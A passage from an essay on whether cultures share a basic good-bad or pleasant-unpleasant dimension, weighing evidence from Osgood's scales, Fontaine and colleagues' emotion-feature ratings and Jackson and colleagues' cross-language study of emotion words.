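Osgood's team needed to translate only the nouns. They could match a Finnish scale with a Japanese one by seeing whether Finns and Japanese placed the same nouns at the same ends, without first deciding what the scales meant. This is a reason to doubt that the result came from translators looking for a foreign word that meant "good" and finding one. That suspicion is a version of Davidson's point that interpreters read their own values into others.

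The method assumes that people think in opposites. Every scale had two ends, so no participant could have shown that they saw things only as good or neutral. The participants were also schoolboys, who may have more in common with one another than their grandparents did.

In 2007 Johnny Fontaine and colleagues used a different method, asking speakers of English, French and Dutch how well 144 features, such as sweating or wanting to run away, fitted each of 24 emotion words. The answers varied along four main dimensions, compared with Osgood's three, and the most important was again pleasantness. However, the three languages and the societies that speak them are closely related.

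Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019) studied vocabulary instead of ratings. They collected cases from 2,474 languages in which a single word covers two concepts, at least one of them an emotion. A Persian word, for example, covers grief and regret, and a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. The connections between emotions varied a good deal between language families, but all 20 families in the study distinguished emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and by how much they activate the body.

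This is better evidence than Osgood's, because nobody asked the speakers to think of opposites. But it concerns only words for feelings, and a language could distinguish sharply between pleasant and unpleasant emotions while dividing good conduct from bad in an unfamiliar way. All these speakers have human bodies, which burn, starve and tire in much the same ways, so we would expect them to agree about pleasure and pain even if minds with other bodies, or with none, classified things quite differently.
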